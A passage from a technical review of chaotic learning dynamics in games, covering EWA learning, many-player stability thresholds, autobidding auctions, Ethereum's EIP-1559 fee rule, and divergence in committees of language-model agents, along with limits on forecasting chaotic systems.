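$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,y_j(t),\qquad x_i(t)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}$$

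Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the payoff from playing $i$ against $j$, and $y_j$ is the opponent's probability of playing $j$. The memory loss $\alpha$ is the fraction of each score lost at every update, and the intensity of choice $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores. The full EWA rule has more parameters, which determine how much players learn from actions they didn't take and whether they add up payoffs or average them. Galla and Farmer's players learn equally from all actions and add up the payoffs. This is the forgetting rule that Sato and Crutchfield studied.

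When steps are small, only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters. An action that always earns $v$ has a score that levels off at $v/\alpha$, so the log-odds between two such actions level off at $\beta/\alpha$ times the difference in their payoffs. A large ratio therefore keeps players close to an even mix. In the published version of the paper, Galla and Farmer (2013) distinguish three regimes:

| Payoffs | Fast forgetting (large $\alpha/\beta$) | Slow forgetting (small $\alpha/\beta$) |
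|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | one stable fixed point | many stable fixed points |
| Negatively correlated | one stable fixed point | limit cycles or chaos |

When players forget quickly, their starting point stops affecting the outcome, but they generally don't reach a Nash equilibrium because they keep playing actions that do badly. Players with long memories settle into one of many possible outcomes (multistability) if they share interests, but often never settle if their interests are partly opposed.

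But chaos isn't most common in the most competitive games. In an exactly zero-sum two-player game with small steps, any amount of forgetting makes the players settle. The chaotic attractors with the highest dimension appeared at about $\Gamma=-0.6$ with almost no forgetting, and Galla and Farmer say they don't know why.

They also calculated where the fixed point loses stability in the limit of infinitely many actions, and the result agreed well with their simulations. The calculation can't show whether the dynamics beyond that boundary are cyclic or chaotic, so the evidence for chaos comes from Lyapunov exponents estimated in the simulations.

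Galla and Farmer used earlier experiments to check whether people might learn in the chaotic range. The fitted parameters from those experiments gave a pooled $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03, which could put games that aren't zero-sum in that range. But the estimates varied a lot between games, and the participants had only a few actions to choose from. The ratio also depends on the units of payoff, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving $\alpha/\beta$.

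### The dimension of the chaotic attractors

The dimension of an attractor measures roughly how many independent ways the state can move on it. Galla and Farmer estimated all 98 Lyapunov exponents, ordered them from largest to smallest, and used the Kaplan–Yorke formula:

$$D=j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}$$

Here $j$ is the largest number of exponents whose sum isn't negative. For example, exponents of 0.05, 0 and −0.10 give $D=2+0.05/0.10=2.5$. Small areas on such an attractor grow while small volumes shrink, so its dimension lies between 2 and 3.

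In random games, the attractors' dimension ranged from low to very high. On the highest-dimensional attractor that Galla and Farmer illustrate, an action could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for a long time and then suddenly become one of the player's most likely choices. High dimensions are difficult to measure. Galla and Farmer ran each simulation for up to a million steps and discarded it if the dimension estimate hadn't settled by then. Only a small fraction of the very high-dimensional runs settled in time, so the averages for that range come from a selected group of runs.

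High dimension makes forecasting from past play much harder, and it also hinders control. A player could look for a past state that resembles the present one and expect the same thing to happen next. This can work on a cycle or a low-dimensional attractor, but finding a past state that matches to within a tenth of the range in each of $D$ directions takes on the order of $10^D$ observations, which is a thousand for $D=3$ and $10^{20}$ for $D=20$.

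Galla and Farmer therefore conjectured that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning rule would lead to high-dimensional chaos. Their simulations covered only one family of rules, so they can't establish this. The abstract of the 2013 version is more cautiously worded and qualifies its conclusion about unpredictability with "at least for some learning algorithms".

In the chaotic regime, the players' total payoff stayed fairly steady for long periods and then fluctuated sharply. Prices in financial markets show similar bursts, and Galla and Farmer suggest that bursts may be a general feature of complicated games. Very large changes were rarer in their games than in markets, which they think may be because real traders have memories of different lengths. Many other processes also produce bursts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that markets are chaotic.

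### More players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the model to any number of players, $p$. Its examples used three players with 20 actions each, $\Gamma=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$. The players settled when $\alpha$ was 0.1 and cycled when it was 0.038. They followed a low-dimensional chaotic attractor when $\alpha$ was 0.037 and a high-dimensional one when it was 0.01.

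Adding players makes it harder for play to settle because each player has more opponents to react to. Suppose everyone has nearly settled and one player's strategy shifts slightly. This changes the other players' payoffs, so they adjust too. With $p$ players, each one is exposed to disturbances from $p-1$ others. In a random game these disturbances push in random directions and partly cancel, so their combined size grows roughly as $\sqrt{p-1}$. For play to settle, forgetting has to damp them faster than the players' reactions pass them on.

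Sanders and colleagues made this precise with the generating-functional method, which physicists developed for systems with random interactions. It averages over all random games and replaces the huge set of coupled equations with one equation for a typical action. That equation includes a random force, whose statistics have to match the behaviour of the action itself. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, the players settle only if

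$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}.$$

The factor $\sqrt e$ appears because players favour some actions over others even when they have settled, which makes the disturbances larger. The threshold rises with the number of players, from about 1.6 for two to 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so for any given $\alpha/\beta$, learning will fail to settle if there are enough players. When there are many players, the threshold is roughly the same for all $\Gamma$ between −1 and 0. With three or more players, learning can fail to settle even in zero-sum games with some forgetting.

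However, the $\beta$ in this formula is rescaled. Random payoffs average out when many opponents randomise, so the payoff differences between a player's actions shrink as the game grows. Sanders and colleagues compensate by letting the actual intensity of choice grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$, where $N$ is the number of actions. With ten players and ten actions, this factor is about 32,000. If the actual intensity stayed fixed as more players joined, the shrinking differences would affect players' choices less and less, and they would settle near an even mix of actions. The result therefore applies to players who react more strongly as payoff differences shrink.

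It also relies heavily on theory, because large games are hard to simulate. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. The largest simulated groups had five players with only four actions each, and they settled at somewhat lower values of $\alpha/\beta$ than the theory predicted. In two-player games, the simulations matched the theory better as the number of actions grew.

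Sanders and colleagues counted a run as chaotic if they found no fixed point or cycle within 500,000 steps. This can overcount chaos, since some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling. They also estimated Lyapunov exponents and reported that most of the irregular behaviour was chaotic, but they chose not to present the estimates.

### Many players with two actions each

Real players often interact in pairs and may have few options. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) studies such a game, named after a physics model of magnets with random interactions. Each player chooses one of two actions and uses it against every other player at once. The players learn by the same form of EWA.

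Let $m_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses the first action minus the probability of choosing the second. If no player has a built-in preference for either action, then close to an even mix

$$\dot m_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,m_j-2\lambda\,m_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is what player $i$ gains by matching player $j$'s action instead of choosing the opposite one. The first term amplifies disturbances and the second damps them. Chan and Galla draw each $A_{ij}$ with variance $\sigma^2/(N-1)$, where $N$ is now the number of players, and $\Gamma$ is the correlation between $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$. In a large random game, the first term can make a disturbance grow at a rate of up to $(1+\Gamma)\sigma$, so the players settle if

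$$\lambda>\frac{(1+\Gamma)\,\sigma}{2}.$$

With $\Gamma=-0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.25. In simulations, 100 players settled at an even mix when $\lambda$ was 0.3 and kept moving irregularly when it was 0.1.

The three regimes are the same as in two-player games with many actions. If the typical stakes against each opponent stay the same as players are added, $\sigma$ grows as $\sqrt{N-1}$, and so does the forgetting needed for learning to settle. Under that condition, the effect of adding players also agrees with the earlier work.

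The results differ for zero-sum games. If every pair of players has exactly opposed interests, the threshold is zero, so any forgetting is enough, no matter how many players there are. Sanders and colleagues studied zero-sum games in which only the sum of everyone's payoffs has to be zero, so some players can still share interests.

Chan and Galla also found that built-in preferences make players more likely to settle. A player who nearly always chooses the same action hardly responds to the others. Charging players for taking part can have a similar effect, because they then take part less often. Chan and Galla sorted their simulation runs by whether they converged, so the runs that didn't converge may include cycles as well as chaos.

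### Chaos with two players and two actions

Chaos doesn't require many players or many actions. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, sorted games with two players and two actions into three classes:

- In dominance-solvable games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other does. Learning settles at a single point.
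- In coordination games, the players want to match, or both want to differ. There are two pure equilibria, and the start can decide which one the players approach.
- In discoordination games, such as matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. If the players react strongly enough, they never settle.

For matching pennies with stakes of one point, the players settle at the even mix if

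$$\beta\le\sqrt{2\alpha-\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this means that $\beta$ can be at most 0.44. Without forgetting, no positive $\beta$ is small enough, as with ordinary MWU.

When the stakes were equal, the players' behaviour above such a threshold was irregular, but the largest Lyapunov exponent was close to zero. Clear chaos appeared in a game with unequal stakes, where one player pays the other 11.8 points if both choose their first action, 1.8 points if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. With $\beta=1$, bands of chaos alternated with cycles as $\alpha$ varied. When the players updated after every round instead of averaging over many, the noise blurred these bands, but the exponent stayed positive at small $\alpha$.

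This chaos needs large steps, because a system with only two probabilities can't be chaotic in continuous time. If the opponent is certain to choose the first action, one update can move a player from an even mix to choosing one action with probability above 99.999%.

Most random games of this size cannot produce cycles or chaos. When payoffs are unrelated, all 16 relevant payoff orderings are equally likely. Twelve give a dominance-solvable game, two a coordination game and two a discoordination game. Only the discoordination games, one in eight, can produce cycles or chaos. In zero-sum games the share rises to one in three. Chaos is therefore possible in very small games but much less common than in large ones.

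### How much depends on the learning rule

Longer memory makes chaos more likely in Galla and Farmer's model partly because players add up past payoffs, so those with longer memories also react more strongly. If they average past payoffs instead, $\beta$ is effectively multiplied by $\alpha$. In matching pennies with $\alpha=0.1$, players settle only if $\beta$ is below about 0.44. At $\beta=2$, players who add up payoffs therefore don't settle, but averaging lowers their effective $\beta$ to 0.2, which lets them settle. With averaging, longer memory makes it easier to settle in this game.

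In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) looked for a property of games that affects convergence under many learning rules. If two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's last action, they end up either at a pure Nash equilibrium or in a loop, as in matching pennies. The researchers drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. After grouping games with the same loops and equilibria, they found that the relative size of the loops explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge.

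By this measure, few large competitive games are safe from non-convergence. With ten actions per player and $\Gamma=-0.7$, only 2.7% have no best-reply loop. Non-convergence became more common as games became more competitive, which seems to conflict with Galla and Farmer's finding that zero-sum games are the most stable. The results probably differ because Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer used much larger steps, which can push players away from a mixed equilibrium even in zero-sum games.

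Learning that fails to converge isn't always chaotic. Chaos was typical under EWA, but under three of the rules, all with unlimited memory, players cycled between actions, with each cycle taking exponentially longer. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats cycles as a middle case between convergence and chaos, because play never settles but is still easy to interpret.

A different learning rule can reverse the effect of adding players. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, studied players who sometimes repeat their last action and otherwise switch to a best reply. They proved that, among random games with a pure Nash equilibrium, the share in which this rule eventually reaches one approaches 100% as the number of players grows. Even with three players and very many actions, the rule fails in at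 most about 1.3% of such games. It works because the players who switch at each step are chosen by chance, so play eventually follows a path out of any loop. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) describes a similar earlier result for players who make best replies in random order.

This doesn't contradict the work of Sanders and colleagues, whose players adjust their probabilities smoothly and simultaneously. The result of Johnston and colleagues is also limited, because about 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium, and the theorem gives no bound on how long players need to find one when it exists.

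### Random games and real ones

In a random game, the payoffs for one action are independent of the payoffs for another. Real payoffs usually have more structure. For example, a shop that charges £10.01 instead of £10.00 will earn almost the same profit, whatever its competitors do.

Galla and Farmer's stability diagram can mislead about how learning will behave in a particular game. They argue that a game's place on the diagram predicts this, since any payoff matrix is a possible draw from the random ensemble, but a possible draw may be very untypical. For example, if a game has 50 actions, each player's payoff depends only on their own action, and the two players' payoffs are unrelated, then $\Gamma=0$, which is in the unstable part of the diagram when memory is long. Yet each player is learning alone and settles without difficulty.

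Chess, one of Galla and Farmer's examples of a complicated game, is also a poor fit because it is a two-player zero-sum game, the type that was most stable in their model.

Coordination and potential games have no best-reply loops. They are very rare among large random games with unrelated or opposed payoffs, but economists and engineers often use them to model situations such as traffic. Their structure helps prevent chaos only if learning is slow enough, as in the two-road game.

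Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer anticipate the objection that real games aren't random. They treat random games as a baseline, as May did with ecosystems. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, which suggests they are more stable than random ones, and ecologists have spent decades trying to explain why. If real competitive games resemble random ones, economists shouldn't assume that players reach equilibrium. If real games differ from random ones, someone needs to explain why.

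That is a good reason to study random games, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular market is chaotic. To estimate that, researchers need to know the market's actual payoffs and how its participants learn.

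## Has chaos been found in auctions, fee markets and groups of AI agents?

Researchers have proved that simplified auctions and fee markets can be chaotic, but none of the studies below shows chaos in a live one. To show it, researchers would have to know the rule participants follow, or fit one to data. They would then start the system many times from almost the same state and check that the runs separate because of the rule, not chance or outside events. A real market runs only once, so in practice this test works only in models and laboratories.

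Even in a laboratory, noise can look like chaos. Suppose noise pushes two runs about $10^{-9}$ apart at every step. If a researcher starts them $10^{-12}$ apart, the gap grows a thousandfold in the first step, which looks like an enormous Lyapunov exponent. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a simple check, which is to repeat the measurement with smaller initial gaps. A real exponent stays the same, while one caused by noise keeps rising.

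### Automated bidders that imitate a circuit

Many online advertisers now give a program a target, such as at least £1 of value for every £1 spent, and the program bids for them. Anagnostides and colleagues studied such bidders in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

A bidder that values an item at $v$ bids $mv$, using the same multiplier $m$ for every item. Let $u_i$ be the total value that bidder $i$ wins minus what it pays. After rescaling the values, the target just requires that $u_i$ isn't negative. In continuous time the multipliers follow

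$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=u_i(m_1,\dots,m_n).$$

A bidder raises its bids to win more when it has value to spare, and lowers them when it has overspent. Earlier work had found quasiperiodic motion in this system. To test whether it could also be chaotic, Anagnostides and colleagues designed a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known to be chaotic. The circuit's state consists of two voltages, $x$ and $y$, and a current, $z$.

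The main obstacle was that in the circuit, a higher $y$ pushes $x$ up. In an auction, a bidder that raises its multiplier makes items more expensive for its rivals, which pushes their multipliers down. The researchers therefore added a helper bidder for each variable, whose multiplier $\bar m$ follows

$$\frac{d\bar m}{dt}=\lambda\,(3-m-\bar m).$$

For large $\lambda$, the helper's multiplier stays close to $3-m$, so it falls when the original bidder's multiplier $m$ rises. A bidder that competes with the helper is therefore affected as if the original bidder were pushing its multiplier up.

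This equation comes from ordinary purchases. The helper wins an item worth $1.95\lambda$ to it and pays $\lambda m$, because the original bidder is the runner-up. It also buys items whose reserve prices (the minimum the seller will accept) exceed their value to it, and loses $\lambda(\bar m-1.05)$ on them. Its net gain is $\lambda(3-m-\bar m)$. A similar choice of items and reserve prices reproduces the circuit's nonlinear part.

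Anagnostides and colleagues proved that such a market can match the circuit's rates of change as closely as desired. With $\lambda=100$, they estimated a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.142, so a small gap between two trajectories doubles roughly every 4.9 units of time. A gap of $10^{-8}$ would grow as large as the multipliers in about 130 units.

The proof doesn't quite establish chaos in the market, because two systems with almost the same rates of change can still behave differently in the long run. An earlier computer-assisted proof showed that Chua's circuit has positive topological entropy. The researchers checked numerically that their market meets the geometric condition used in that proof, but didn't prove it. They also needed a much larger $\lambda$ for this check than for the exponent. Together, the check and the exponent are strong numerical evidence of chaos.

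Chaos in continuous time matters because large steps can't be its cause. Drivers in the two-road game stop being chaotic if they react weakly enough. If these bidders instead update in rounds with a small learning rate $\eta$, they follow nearly the same dynamics more slowly. A small gap between two runs then doubles about every $4.9/\eta$ rounds, or every 4,900 rounds at $\eta=0.001$. Lowering the learning rate makes the gap grow more slowly but doesn't remove the chaos.

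However, the market needs a carefully chosen set of items and reserve prices. Chua's circuit is chaotic over a broad range of component values, so small changes to the market probably wouldn't remove the chaos. This doesn't show how often real markets resemble this one, and the researchers didn't use data from live auctions.

### Two bidders with large steps

Chaos needs a much simpler market if bidders update in large steps. Suppose two bidders each value their favourite item at 2 and the other item at 1. If they start with the same multiplier $m$, each wins its favourite and pays $m$. With an exponential update like that of MWU, the multiplier follows

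$$m_{t+1}=m_t\,e^{\eta(2-m_t)}.$$

This is the Ricker model, which biologists use for fish populations. At equilibrium $m=2$, and each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth. When $\eta$ is below 1, a multiplier that starts near 2 converges to 2. At $\eta=\ln3$, or about 1.10, the multiplier can alternate between 1 and 3. Anagnostides and colleagues proved Li-Yorke chaos for $\eta$ of at least $\ln5$, about 1.61.

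Bidding below an item's value never helps, so a sensible program would keep $m$ at 1 or above. With that limit, the same two bidders settle into a two-step cycle instead of behaving chaotically, even at a high learning rate.

Chaos doesn't always affect average performance. In simulations of the two-bidder market, average revenue stayed at 4, its equilibrium value. As with the log-odds in the two-road game, the changes in $\ln m$ cancel in the long run, so each bidder pays 2 on average.

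By contrast, average performance got much worse in the example where a single bidder follows the logistic map. At $r=4$, the map's known long-run distribution implies that the value won and the revenue both average $4/3$, a third below the equilibrium level of 2. The bidder still meets its spending target on average.

### Ethereum's transaction fee

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record that groups transactions into blocks. Since August 2021, its software has set a base fee by a fixed rule called EIP-1559:

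$$b_{t+1}=b_t\Big(1+d\,\frac{g_t-T}{T}\Big).$$

Here $b_t$ is the fee per unit of computation, $g_t$ is how much computation the block uses, and $T$ is the target, half the block's capacity. With $d=0.125$, a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%.

The rule is public, so researchers know it exactly, but they have to model how users respond to each fee. Since a single price adjusts to many users, any chaos here would come from overshooting, as in the two-road game.

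*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the same number of users arrives before every block. Users pay if the fee is no more than their transaction is worth to them, and otherwise leave. When many transactions are worth about the same, a 12.5% change in the fee can price out nearly everyone or no one. In one example, 3,000 transactions, each worth between 200 and 230, competed for 1,000 places. The fee stayed near its equilibrium, but blocks swung between full and empty.

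A wider range of users' values makes the fee more stable. If just enough users arrive to fill each block and their values are spread evenly, the convergence theorem applies to $d=0.125$ as long as the width of the range is at least 14% of the average value.

For any step size $d$, some pattern of demand makes the fee Li-Yorke chaotic. At $d=0.125$, with values spread evenly from 200 to 220, the three-step cycle that implies chaos appeared when demand was five times capacity but not when it was twice capacity.

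The later paper *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) describes the fee as provably chaotic under almost all realistic market conditions. This claim is too strong. The theorem shows only that some pattern of demand produces chaos, and Li-Yorke chaos can exist even when almost every starting point leads to a regular cycle. In one of the paper's own simulations, the fee alternated between two values at $d=0.125$. Chaos appeared mostly above $d=0.3$ and in a narrow band between about 0.08 and 0.1.

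### What the blockchain records show

*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined the first few weeks under the new rule. During a calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency), while block sizes swung between extremes. Over the whole period, 24% of blocks were more than 95% full, yet the average block was 52.3% full, close to the target of 50%.

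The researchers call these swings chaotic and attribute them to the size of the fee updates. Overshooting probably contributed, but chance could have too. Blocks then arrived at random intervals averaging about 13 seconds, so many more transactions came in before some blocks than before others. A noisy two-step cycle could also look much like chaos in these records, and nobody can rerun the market from a slightly different fee to tell the two apart.

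After Ethereum switched to fixed 12-second intervals in September 2022, average block size fell from 2.9% to about 2.0% above the target. Leonardos and colleagues suggest that more regular arrivals may explain the drop, though less congestion is another possibility.

The variation has persisted. *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ambrosia and Mizrach, 2026) found that between 37.7% and 48.5% of blocks exceeded the target on any given day from January 2024 to March 2026. The share showed no clear downward trend, even though block capacity doubled. These daily shares can't show whether the variation comes from chaos or random demand either.

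The average block size stays near the target because of the fee update rule, not because of chaos. A full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one multiplies it by 0.875, so one of each multiplies it by 0.984. If full and empty blocks were equally common, the fee would keep falling. For the fee to stay within bounds, about 53.1% of blocks must be full, which puts the average 6.3% above the target.

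Leonardos and colleagues proved that the long-run average always lies between the target and this limit. They also showed that an exponential version of the rule, in which a full block and an empty one cancel out, meets the target exactly. *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* (2025) gives a related guarantee that the total size of any run of consecutive blocks can exceed the target total by only a fixed amount.

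The blockchain records are consistent with the bound, but that isn't evidence of chaos, because the same bound applies whether the fee cycles, moves chaotically or jumps at random.

### Feedback loops and chaos in risk reports

Reports on AI risk often discuss chaos together with other kinds of instability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, lists "destabilising dynamics" as a risk factor, meaning that systems which adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable. One of its examples is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to each other.

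In the flash crash, sales lowered prices and lower prices triggered more sales. This is an ordinary feedback loop, which can be predictable once it starts. To call the crash chaotic, we would need evidence that a tiny change in earlier conditions would have made the day go very differently. The report lists chaos separately, and the evidence for it comes from models of learning like those in the earlier sections.

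In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call that report the closest study to their own. They include a scenario in which different AI agents cause chaotic behaviour in an energy market, which illustrates a possible risk but doesn't measure it.

### Committees of language models

Experiments on language models can avoid some of these problems because researchers can repeat them. But the models in these experiments weren't learning in the sense used so far, because their parameters stayed fixed and the agents only reacted to the text they were given. The state of the system is therefore the conversation, not strategies that the agents update.

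In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran committees of five agents through 20 rounds of discussion on 12 policy scenarios. In each round, every agent wrote an argument and stated its preferences among three options. They averaged the five agents' preferences and measured the distance between runs, $D(t)$. Their divergence index is the slope of $\ln D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20.

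One set of committees ran on a single processor with models that always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). This excluded sampling noise, so exact reruns were identical. The committees then received 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions with different formatting. Their preferences diverged in nearly all the scenarios, and the final decision often changed. When agents answered once without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to these changes.

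A second set of committees used commercial models over the internet. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random choice, to zero and kept the prompt the same. The runs still diverged. In one scenario, the index was:

| | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for all agents | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Different models | 0.095 | 0.052 |

Mixing models or assigning roles increased divergence, but doing both increased it no more than assigning roles alone. Reducing the number of past arguments the agents could see from 15 to 3 lowered divergence in all four scenarios tested.

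An index of 0.022 means that the distance grew by a factor of about 1.5 over the 17 steps between rounds 3 and 20, and 0.095 means that it grew by a factor of five. That is too little to tell exponential growth from, say, linear growth. In the commercial runs, fresh noise in every round could also have pushed the committees apart without chaos.

The runs on a single processor are better evidence, because sampling noise can't explain their sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity could still reflect multistability, with slightly different wording leading committees to settle on different options. Shimao and colleagues say they haven't proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

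Other experiments on groups show different kinds of behaviour. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared eight parallel runs per condition for 13 populations of language-model agents. Under social influence, the groups' choices stayed different from the agents' independent choices. This looks like an ordinary feedback loop, because chance can give an option an early lead, which then attracts more support. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) measured the effect of noise by varying the temperature as agents tried to agree on a word. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), discussions settled within the range of beliefs inferred for the agents.

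### Evidence from single models

Two runs of a language model can diverge even when it works alone. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a model that worked on the same programming task twice at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, differed at the 94th and ended with opposite outcomes. Researchers who study a group of agents have to rule out this kind of variation before they can attribute divergence to the interaction.

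A Lyapunov exponent is also hard to define for text, because text changes in whole tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed the internal states of a single model after a small disturbance. The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs shrank at first, because both were still producing the same tokens, then jumped once their tokens differed. The paper therefore reports strong sensitivity but no reliable overall exponent.

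*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* gives the clearest evidence of chaos, in a feedback loop that works with continuous values. For three families of models, the loop was chaotic over large parts of the range of settings. The paper estimated the Lyapunov exponent from how quickly two runs $10^{-6}$ apart separated, resetting the gap after every step. In longer tests, 319 settings showed no cycle within 100,000 steps, and all but one of these kept a positive exponent. At the other settings, the loop began to repeat after a transient, which in some cases lasted 97,500 steps. A discussion of 20 rounds is too short to rule out such a transient.

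This loop is neither a group of agents nor a learner, but the study shows why researchers need to check carefully for noise. In early runs with a 70-billion-parameter model, rounding in a single low-precision calculation produced positive exponents that weren't real.

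## What can and cannot be predicted about a chaotic learning system?

An observer can forecast a chaotic trajectory for a while, but each extra stretch of forecast requires many times more precision. No general method can answer certain questions about where learning eventually leads, even given the exact learning rule and starting point. Long-run averages are often much easier to predict, and in the two-road game some follow from a few lines of algebra.

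### The prediction horizon

Suppose an observer knows the learning rule but has the starting strategies wrong by a small amount $\delta_0$. As long as the error stays small, it grows on average like $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If the observer can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the forecast is useful until $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}=\Delta$, which gives

$$t=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

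With $\lambda=0.1$ per step and a tolerance of 0.1, an initial error of $10^{-6}$ gives a horizon of about 115 steps. Reducing the initial error a millionfold, to $10^{-12}$, extends the horizon to about 253 steps, because each extra correct digit adds about 23. Halving $\lambda$ instead would extend the original horizon almost as far, to about 230 steps.

The formula is only a rule of thumb because the growth rate varies along a trajectory. In Fujimoto and colleagues' games with memory, for example, the gap grew mostly while the players were near the edges. The exponent also has to be estimated. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, recommend running the system until its statistics stop changing, starting a second run a tiny distance away, and plotting the logarithm of the gap against time. The slope of the straight part of the plot is the estimate.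 For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model from weather research, the average of ten such runs gave 0.929, compared with 0.905 from a more careful method. That difference would change the horizon by less than 3%.

Errors in the rule are worse than errors in the start because they recur. If the observer's model is off by $\varepsilon$ at every step and the errors all push the same way, the total after $t$ steps is about

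$$\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{e^\lambda-1}.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$, a recurring error of $10^{-6}$ has the same effect as an initial error nearly ten times as large, and the prediction horizon falls from 115 steps to 93. In the two-road game, an observer whose estimate of the reaction strength $a$ is slightly wrong makes a new error every day that traffic is away from equilibrium.

Rounding also introduces errors repeatedly. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about $2\times10^{-16}$. With the same exponent and tolerance, a simulation that starts from exactly the right state and uses exactly the right rule would stop tracking the true trajectory after roughly 315 steps. Arithmetic with 150 digits would extend this to about 3,400 steps.

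An observer who doesn't know the exact starting point might use the average of all the possible trajectories as a forecast. Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, tried this for rock-paper-scissors with players who take turns updating their strategies with MWU. They began with 400 starting points in a small square. The points later spread over the whole strategy space, and their variance grew by a factor of 400, so a typical distance between them grew by a factor of about 20. Their average was a poor forecast because many of the points were far from it.

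When players take turns, the update preserves volume in the space of cumulative strategies and payoffs. The set of possible states can get longer and thinner while its volume stays the same, so Feng and colleagues measure uncertainty by variance instead. They proved that in a simpler model, where strategies can be any numbers and the penalty is quadratic, the variance of the strategies grows exponentially if the players update at the same time and stays bounded if they take turns. But this exponential growth is the outward spiral of the $xy$ game, so the error does not grow relative to the size of the strategies.

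### Forecasting from data

An observer who does not know the learning rule may have to infer it from past behaviour. This is hardly a disadvantage when the system is small and the data are perfect. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, fitted high-degree polynomials to predict the Lorenz system's next state from its current one. They counted a forecast as valid until its error reached half a standard deviation of the system's normal variation.

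Earlier data-driven methods had reached at most 13 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$). The new method reached 36. A standard numerical solver that used the true equations reached 32 in 64-bit arithmetic and 35 in 512-bit arithmetic. The last three results are close because the horizon, measured in Lyapunov times, is $\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)$, which is about 35 for a tolerance of $\Delta = 0.5$ and an initial error of $\delta_0 = 2\times10^{-16}$. The polynomials were accurate enough that the precision of the starting state was the main limit. When the data were also supplied in 512-bit precision, the horizon rose to 105 Lyapunov times.

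Schötz and Boers conclude that forecasting low-dimensional chaotic systems from noise-free data is effectively a solved problem, but data on learning agents are usually high-dimensional and noisy. High dimension makes it hard to forecast by fitting a polynomial to the data. A polynomial of degree 8 has 165 terms in three variables, but about 300 billion in 98 variables, the dimension of Galla and Farmer's games with 50 actions per player. Other methods may work better in high dimensions, but they would still need an accurate starting state.

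An outside observer typically sees the agents' actions but not their mixed strategies. Estimating a probability near one half from a million independent actions leaves a typical error of 0.0005, even if the agent's strategy doesn't change during that time. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, that error gives a prediction horizon of 53 steps. Extending the horizon by 23 steps would take a hundred million actions in total. Observers can do better by looking for starting states that fit the whole history of play, since many states that look alike now imply different pasts.

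Rare actions are even harder to predict. In Galla and Farmer's games, an observer could not tell a probability of $10^{-72}$ from one of $10^{-30}$ using any realistic record of play, but the difference affects how long an action takes to become popular again. An observer who can see the agents' internal scores could forecast much better than one who only watches them play.

### What learning dynamics can imitate

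Learners in a game can follow the Lorenz system exactly. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) built a game with 11 actions per player in which replicator dynamics reproduce the system after a change of coordinates. Both players have the same payoff matrix and start with the same strategy, so a single set of 11 probabilities describes them both.

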